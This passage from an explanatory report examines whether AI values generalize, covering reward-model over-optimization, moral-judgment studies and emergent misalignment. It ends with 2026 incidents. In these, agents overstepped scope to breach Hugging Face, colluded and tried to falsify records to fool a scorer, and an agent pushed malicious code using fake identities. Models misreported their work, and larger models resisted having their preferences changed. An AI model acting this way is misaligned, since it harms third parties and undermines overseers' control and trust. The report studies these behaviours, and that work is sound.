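The ten reward models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the small and large ones lost similar amounts of accuracy on the altered items. The losses were also similar for the two types of model in the study, those that output a score and language models that name the better response. Among the seven that output a score, the model that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

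Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and a paraphrase y′ of it, by minimizing

(r(y) − human score)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

where a larger α demands more consistency. The table gives accuracy before and after the alterations.

| Type of item | Ordinary training | With paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
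| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty also helped with alterations that looked nothing like paraphrases, which suggests that the model relied somewhat less on surface features in general. But on safety, accuracy after the alterations was slightly lower than with ordinary training, perhaps because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. The alterations still caused large drops in accuracy on code and mathematics.

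### Outputs from a changing policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy's outputs drift away from the responses that annotators compared. Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its success in this setting and in an easier one, where a fixed language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the easier setting, the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score across 113 reward models.

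In the harder setting, the researchers trained a policy against each of 17 reward models. The benchmark was useful mainly for identifying weak reward models. Suitable reward models with scores from about 50% to 69% produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models often gave no improvement because they were built on a different language model from the policy's or had learned from different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

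*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the shift in prompts from the shift in responses. The factor B, which limited how much an error rate can grow under a new distribution, becomes the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If no prompt becomes more than 10 times as likely and no response to a prompt more than 100 times as likely, the reward model's average error can grow by at most 1,000-fold. Developers can estimate the prompt factor before training starts, but the response factor changes as the policy learns.

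Some reward models stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge and checked its scores against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy never learned to get higher rewards than its answers merited. The evidence comes from one small policy, a fairly short training run and questions with known answers.

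### Implicit and explicit reward models

Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model that can share the same language model, data and loss. They differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model works much like a linear probe. It takes the representation h of the prompt and response and computes

r = u · h

where u is a list of learned weights. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the response y after the prompt x:

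r = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the language model before preference training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization is a popular method for training a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It also produces an implicit reward model.

Suppose every response is a single word, the representations stay fixed, and annotators prefer "Yes" to "No". An explicit model raises the score of anything represented more like "Yes" than like "No". If the language model represents words by meaning, "Sure" therefore gains on "Nope". In the implicit model, the loss depends only on the output weights for "Yes" and "No", so training doesn't change the weights for "Sure" and "Nope". Their rewards stay equal, and the model can only guess between them. With longer responses, it can do worse than chance. If two words fit the same place in a sentence, making one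 more likely can make the other less likely, so rewarding one response may lower the reward of another that means the same.

In a controlled test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on four responses that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were 100% accurate, while the implicit models were about 2% accurate, meaning they almost always preferred the wrong response. Results with ordinary preference data were more mixed.

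| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in another form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did much worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, but better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so the paper's title does not hold for every kind of shift. Razin and colleagues do not explain why implicit models did better there.

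They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The models had to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Implicit models recognized them with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce any. This fits Millidge's claim that judging is easier than doing.

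Both kinds of reward model start from the same language model, so the comparison is also relevant to the hope that pretraining supplies the right concepts. Even when a language model represents paraphrases as similar, a reward model built on it can rank them wrongly because of how it computes the score.

### Over-optimization

Even a fairly accurate reward model overrates some outputs, so choosing the output with the highest score favours overrated outputs as well as good ones. As a system searches harder, overrated outputs can make up a larger share of its choices. Over-optimization begins when higher scores come with worse outputs.

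Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurements of overoptimization. Having humans judge every output would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling (generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score).

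They measured how far optimization had moved the outputs by the KL divergence from the original policy, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gain in true reward from best-of-n followed

gain = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150. At n = 60,000 it is down to 0.66, although the selected responses have higher scores than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

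Random error alone would not produce such a decline. If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score would still bring half a point of true reward on average. The decline therefore points to something worse than noise of this kind, such as errors concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

Policies optimized against larger reward models reached higher peaks in true reward, and more preference data helped once there were over about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not exploit the reward model more. All of these were GPT-3 models, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward scores, so the experiment could not reveal errors that this model shared with the smaller ones.

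Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of answers. Correcting for the tendency to reward long answers did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

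More data raise the limit slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If optimization is unrestricted, going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. Allowing K to grow much faster than the logarithm of the data invites over-optimization.

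The proof assumes that each response's true reward is independent of all the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, and learning a general concept is impossible. Real reward models could in principle do better. Yet when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the same type of curve explained 97–99% of the variation. Other mechanisms could produce that curve, so the fit doesn't show that the models learned no general concept. But it gives no sign of a point at which they have learned what the larger model rewards and no longer need more examples.

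### Low average error and high regret

A policy's regret is the difference between the true reward of the best possible policy and its own. A reward model with low average error can still lead to a policy with high regret. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except one. That response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the test distribution and a true reward of 0, but the model scores it 1. The best other response scores 0.9. The average error is only 0.0001, yet a policy that maximizes the score will always give the bad response, for a regret of 0.9. If the bad response were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

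A guarantee is possible if every response has at least some probability p_min under the test distribution. With an average error of ε, the error on any single response is then at most ε/p_min. The policy can lose that much by overrating its choice and as much again by underrating the best response, so

regret ≤ 2ε / p_min

This is nearly useless for language. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible 100-word replies, so p_min can't exceed 10^−400.

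Developers often limit the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, but the limit must be tight to help. If the original policy gives the bad response once in 10,000 times, a new policy that always gives it has a divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2, and one that gives it half the time has a divergence of about 3.9. The best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues went up to a divergence of about 10. A limit well below 3.9 would keep the bad response fairly rare but also restrict how much the policy can improve.

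Another option is to lower the reward model's scores wherever its training data are thin. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. The proof requires coverage, meaning roughly that the preference data include the kinds of responses a good policy would give. Lowering scores in this way is similar to Millidge's suggestion that a judge can treat anything unfamiliar as bad. It works only if the reward model can detect that a response is unfamiliar, which it might not do for a harmful engineering plan.

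### Ensembles, fresh labels and reasoning judges

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. It can use the lowest score, so that a policy gets an undeserved high score only if every model overrates the output. In their review of earlier research, Oprea and Bâra conclude that ensembles, and reward models made by averaging the weights of several others, hold up better under distribution shift but still have blind spots that a policy can exploit. An ensemble also can't catch the mistakes that capable models tend to share.

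Fresh labels deal with the shift more directly. Annotators compare outputs from the current policy, developers update the reward model, and the cycle repeats. This keeps the training data close to what the policy produces, so B stays small. But each round covers only outputs the policy has already produced. Similarly, researchers kept finding new attacks on KataGo even as its developer added the latest ones to its training. Fresh labels also help only if annotators can judge the new outputs, which becomes harder as policies surpass them in ability.

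Reasoning models can work through an answer before they judge it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, had the highest mathematics score among the leading models on RewardBench 2, at 89.8%, against 77.6% for the overall leader. It scored 88.1% on safety and 80.5% on whether an answer keeps to the question, both below that leader. Newer judges may be better at both. The pattern makes sense if reasoning helps most where it can establish the right answer, while a judgment about harm also depends on what people value.

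*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. An answer key is enough for a mathematics problem, but if a plan has side effects that neither the annotators nor the other models foresee, the first independent evidence may come only after someone carries it out.

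## Value judgments in unfamiliar cases

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what is right and wrong. The results bear on three claims that people often confuse: that models can predict human moral judgments, that a model's own judgments are consistent (it doesn't prefer A to B in one wording and B to A in another), and that models act on those judgments. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, because a con artist can know what other people would condemn and do it anyway, and a fanatic's judgments can be consistent even though almost nobody shares them.

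### Familiar scenarios and reworded ones

Models predict human judgments of ordinary cases very well. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that this worked because the scenarios resembled text in the model's training data. They changed the meaning of 30 scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

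| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Centaur is the same Llama model fine-tuned on about ten million responses from psychology experiments, and this extra training made little difference here. On average, the new wording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points, Llama's by 1.2 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4.

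| Action, original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Trapping stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

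The near-perfect agreement on the original scenarios is only weak evidence that a model can do more than sort actions into good and bad. People rated every scenario clearly good or clearly bad, with averages about two points or more from neutral. A rater that gave all the good actions one score and all the bad actions another would have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages.

People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios. The average standard deviation of their ratings rose from 1.6 to 2.2 points, and 11 of the 30 averages fell within a point of neutral. Some people may also have misread the text, since participants on average approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection. But nearly 190 people rated each version, so the averages are fairly precise, and the disagreement doesn't explain why the models failed to match them. People disagreed most about freeing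 rightfully convicted prisoners. GPT-4o-mini rated this close to 3.8 on all ten tries, so its answers didn't indicate that the case was controversial.

Other models also seem too definite where people are divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews repetitions of the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models closely match people's overall preferences but apply them almost without exception, whereas human responses are more graded.

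Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by similarity of wording rather than meaning. That is too strong for Llama, which changed its ratings about half as much as people did, and GPT-4o-mini did respond to the change from cats to rats. All four models are also old, and newer ones may be more sensitive to small changes in wording. A model that misreads "shave" as "shame" may have a good concept of humiliation, but a monitor with that weakness would still miss a harmful plan that differs from a harmless one by a single word.

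Short scenarios also make the task easier for the model, because they state the morally relevant facts and little else. In a plan for a chemical plant, the sentence about drainage would be one of thousands. Testing whether models notice such facts requires a different design, such as that of *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which uses new scenarios to test moral sensitivity and compares models with professional philosophers and non-experts.

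### Preferences that become more coherent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether models' preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders, because models that have no clear preference often pick the same letter every time.

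If preferences are coherent, a utility function can summarize them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for some randomness by giving each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. They fitted the numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets formed a cycle.

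Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had utilities more similar to each other. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data cause it. Huh and colleagues described a similar convergence in models' representations rather than their evaluations.

The similarity has at least two other possible causes. Most of the models were chat versions, which developers train to behave in similar ways, so it could come from that later training. Better reading comprehension would also produce some of it, since any model that understands the sentences and has roughly ordinary preferences will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike. The study also didn't compare the models with real people. It used a language model to simulate politicians and citizens, so the models' convergence with each other doesn't show that they were converging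 on human values.

Many people would reject some of these trends. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed in future, which developers may need to do to correct a mistake. But larger models also became strongly averse to gaining power by coercion, a trend most people would welcome.

The results that attracted most attention concern a single model, GPT-4o. It seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives in each country with

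U(N) = a · ln N + b

If a is the same for both countries, an exchange rate of ten to one means that their values of b differ by a · ln 10, so nationality affects the model's choices as much as a tenfold difference in the number of lives. This can happen because nationality has a large effect or because the number of lives has a very small one. For example, if a were 0.2 and every variance were 1, a model with this exchange rate would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time, and would choose ten American lives over one American life equally often. Such a weak response to numbers is strange, but it is different from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese life.

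Models may not share such preferences either. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials on dilemmas involving attributes such as race or gender. Every model showed significant biases, but their preferences differed by model type and dilemma. Models' utilities can therefore converge on average even if the models disagree about whom to favour.

### Changes of format and wording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o but added a neutral option. GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed the neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others.

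The neutral answers make it hard to call the exchange rates deeply held values, but the forced choices may still be meaningful. Chat models learn to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o might deny its preferences if asked outright. A system that allocates scarce medicine also can't always choose "no preference", so a slight tendency could decide who gets it.

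Models' answers to survey questions also depend on how the questions are presented. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked the models to reply with an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries. Human answers also depend on survey format, but the study didn't test people with the same changes.

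When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers differed from human answers about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. With prompts tuned on examples of human answers, they still differed almost twice as much. The ability to predict average moral ratings therefore doesn't extend to predicting what particular groups think.

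Tests that use moral dilemmas have the same problem. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about how well models agree with people on these tasks cannot be upheld.

Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks and found that the models' utilities were stable. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels and various phrasings of the question, even when the question came after a long software task. The findings are compatible, because a correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes depends mostly on large gaps in utility, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid. Changing the labels won't reverse a preference that strong, but it may well reverse a close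 one. Moral dilemmas are close by design, so a correlation over all outcomes is weak evidence of how stable a model's choices in them are.

Some inconsistencies are systematic. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to realistic dilemmas with those of people, including a representative sample of 285 Americans. People tend to judge harm from doing something more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate needs help while you are on an important call, and it would be contradictory to answer "no" both to leaving the call and to staying on it.

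PsyPost reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but Centaur and the version of Llama trained only to predict text did not. The biases therefore probably came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If so, a model can learn something closer to human judgment from text and then lose part of it through training intended to improve its behaviour.

### Training on insecure code

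Testing whether models act on their judgments is harder. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over from forced choices to free answers, but these answers are still only statements about what a model would do.

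Experiments that change a model's behaviour in one area and then examine its behaviour in others give better evidence of how judgments connect to behaviour. The best known is the source of the insecure-code example at the start of this report. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

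On eight questions unrelated to code, the model gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers selected the questions, these figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

The control experiments narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Result |
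|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | Broad misbehaviour |
| Secure code | No broad misbehaviour |
| The same insecure code, requested for a purpose such as teaching | No broad misbehaviour |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Complies with harmful requests, but no broad misbehaviour |

In their first report on the effect, Betley, Tan and colleagues repeated the training ten times with insecure code and six times with each control, so the difference doesn't come from a single unusual run. The third row is the most informative because the code is identical and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the code matters, not just its content. An assistant betrays a user by secretly adding a flaw to their program, but helps them by writing the same flaw for a security class.

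The effect doesn't depend on code. Betley and colleagues also trained models on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, after removing that instruction from the data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the trained models misbehaved, especially when questions had the same format as the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that this kind of training could still cause misbehaviour when researchers filtered out such numbers. In other studies, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports had similar effects, with models misbehaving at rates of up to 40%.

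### Why the effect spreads

Part of the explanation seems to be that behaving badly in general is easy for a model to learn. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which a rank-1 adapter was enough to teach it. A rank-1 adapter is about the smallest standard way to fine-tune a network. It adds the product of two lists of numbers to a table of the network's parameters. If the network already has a direction that represents bad behaviour, a small push along it will make insecure code more likely, along with the other bad behaviour it represents. To learn to write insecure code but behave well otherwise, the network would need to treat code as an exception.

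Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a secondhand account of a conference paper, reports two results that fit this explanation. The general solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one, and separate training runs arrived at the same representation of the general solution. Experts the researchers surveyed beforehand had not predicted that misbehaviour would spread.

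In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the training schedule, but found no run that fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that misbehaviour spreads unevenly across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how well it behaves on that question afterwards. Training shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, as one would expect if both shifts depend on something general.

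That general concept doesn't come from assistant training. Betley and colleagues got the same effect in a model trained only to predict text, once they put the questions into a format it could answer. This model misbehaved more often than the assistant version, although they tested only one pair of models this way.

### A general concept of bad conduct

Optimists see emergent misalignment as some of the strongest evidence that models learn broad value concepts. Insecure code, reckless medical advice and praise for tyrants share few words, yet the model groups them together, as people would. The effect was also stronger in more capable models. The concept seems to cover more than text that sounds evil, because the flawed code came without comment and the model distinguished between giving users flawed code they hadn't asked for and providing it for a lesson at their request.

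The experiment also bears on the fourth step of the optimistic argument, where Belrose and Pope expect training to connect easily learned values to decisions. Here training did connect a general concept to behaviour in many areas at once, but the behaviour was bad, and any concept of right and wrong the model retained didn't prevent it. Developers could also cause this by accident. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and training signals often contain such flaws, as the Goodfire post on alignment pointed out.

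It is unclear how closely the concept matches the human one. Many of the answers sound like a stock villain's, and the model might be imitating villains from fiction and internet arguments without having a general grasp of harm. Security flaws are a subtle kind of harm, but programmers have written about them at length, so the model had many chances to learn that they are bad. Researchers could test how far the concept extends by giving the fine-tuned model engineering tasks in which one of several designs does harm that nobody has written about, such as poisoning a river through a newly invented process. If the model chose the harmful design more often than the control models did, the concept would extend beyond familiar villainy. If it chose the harmful design no more often but still praised dictators, the concept would be closer to "what bad people say and do in text".

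## Conduct of AI agents in situations not foreseen in training

Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by asking a model questions and judging its answers. Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, give more direct evidence because they take actions. In 2026, several agents went far beyond what anyone had authorized, in situations their operators had not planned for.

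An agent that exceeds its authority may have misclassified the act as permitted, in which case its concept of permission failed in a new situation. Or it may have recognized the limit and ignored it, in which case the concept held but did not govern what the agent did. Misclassification would count against step three of the optimistic argument, that shared concepts hold on new inputs. Ignoring a recognized limit would count against step four, that a system's goals are built from those concepts.

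### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models, running with reduced safeguards, "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The most detailed account of their reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

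Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve some data as proof. The instructions said any other route would count as failure. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, though they didn't intend this. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without the flaw, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject it. OpenAI wasn't actually checking which route they had used. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

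METR found that agents often stated that their actions were outside the task, and it saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early reports had suggested that the models misclassified their conduct. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models may not even have considered it cheating.

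This finding comes from AI classifiers that METR ran on only 10 to 30 transcripts. Even if none of 30 random transcripts showed an agent mistaking the attack for part of the task, up to about 10% of the agents could still have done so. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of their analysis, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents. That bias would make the agents look less aware of wrongdoing, so it doesn't easily explain the finding.

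The agents' behaviour also suggests that they understood the rule. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions to mislead the scorer. An agent that thought its shortcut was allowed would have had little reason to hide it. This is good evidence that they knew they were supposed to use the specified flaw, but weaker evidence that they thought harming Hugging Face was wrong.

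A few agents held back. One judged that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, citing ethical risks. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. METR thinks the vetoing agent probably took part in the break-in too. Ethical concerns affected some decisions but rarely limited what the agents did in any important way. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Only three to six agents in the whole dataset considered alerting a human, and none did.

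Misclassification may still have contributed if agents were wrong about who could give them permission. Some treated the group as an authority, and METR notes they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. An agent could know its user had authorized only one server but wrongly believe that other agents could authorize more. The investigators did not examine this possibility.

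A desire for a high score doesn't fully explain the agents' conduct either. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR had AI classifiers tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail.

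The breach partly supports the optimistic argument. Agents judged an attack on an outside company to be "out of scope", much as people would, so this concept seems to have held up in an unusual case. But most of the agents that had joined the group attacked anyway. Sharing a concept with people doesn't ensure that an agent will act on it, which is close to Soares's point that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it.

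The situation may not have been entirely new to the models, however. According to METR, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Training may have encouraged this behaviour, but the investigation did not cover how it arose. The breach therefore does not reliably show how agents act in situations unlike those in their training.

A separate monitor might have stopped the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, shared concepts can be useful for oversight even when the agent doesn't act on them. But OpenAI made this claim after the incident, when it already knew what the safeguards had to detect.

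### Attacks on real developers in UK tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorized actions in its own cybersecurity tests later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had to solve challenges on simulated networks but also had access to the real internet. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

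| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In 112 of the 122 runs, AISI found no such action. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, Mythos 5, so they are not 19 independent failures. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. The investigation found no resulting harm, but in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

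There is more evidence of misclassification here than in the Hugging Face breach. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report, according to which the agent seemed to mistakenly believe that the project was connected to its task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real" (GitHub hosts the project). The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions had real-world effects.

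The instructions were also open to misunderstanding. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and errors in some runs led them to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But the errors can't explain every case, because in some runs an agent behaved this way despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. According to the diagram Willison reproduces, it then waited a few minutes before posting support from a second fake account, so that the support would look independent. The agent clearly understood what would deceive people. But if it thought the developers were part of the exercise, it may have considered deceiving them legitimate, like bluffing in poker. It may have had a good concept of deception but been wrong about who it was deceiving.

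### Tests with explicit limits

In some later tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, AISI made an innocent misunderstanding less likely by telling the model that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it attacked even after AISI had given it that instruction.

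GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. This falls between the two explanations, because the model recognized the limit but may have misjudged whether it was binding. If the model suspected it was in a simulation, it may have been right that the action was harmless. According to Eastern Eye, AISI acknowledged that such suspicions could have affected the results, and that the tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards. AISI still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions.

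OpenAI reports the opposite trend. In its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results can be true, because a model can respect limits more often on average but less often in the kind of task where a violation could do the most harm.

In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not passed the company's own tests (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users.

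Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it is still hard to make an agent persist through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

It's unclear from these accounts whether GPT-6.1 Astra recognized the limits it crossed. A model that continues without asking may believe it has permission, and a false report of its work could be either a mistake or a deception. But the model got better at completing tasks and worse at staying within scope, so greater capability doesn't automatically make a model better at observing limits. The decision also shows that a developer can catch such a problem before release, at least when its tests expose it.

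### How often agents ignore limits, and why

These incidents don't show how often agents knowingly exceed their authority, because dramatic failures are more likely to become known than ordinary successes. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many tasks such agents carried out.

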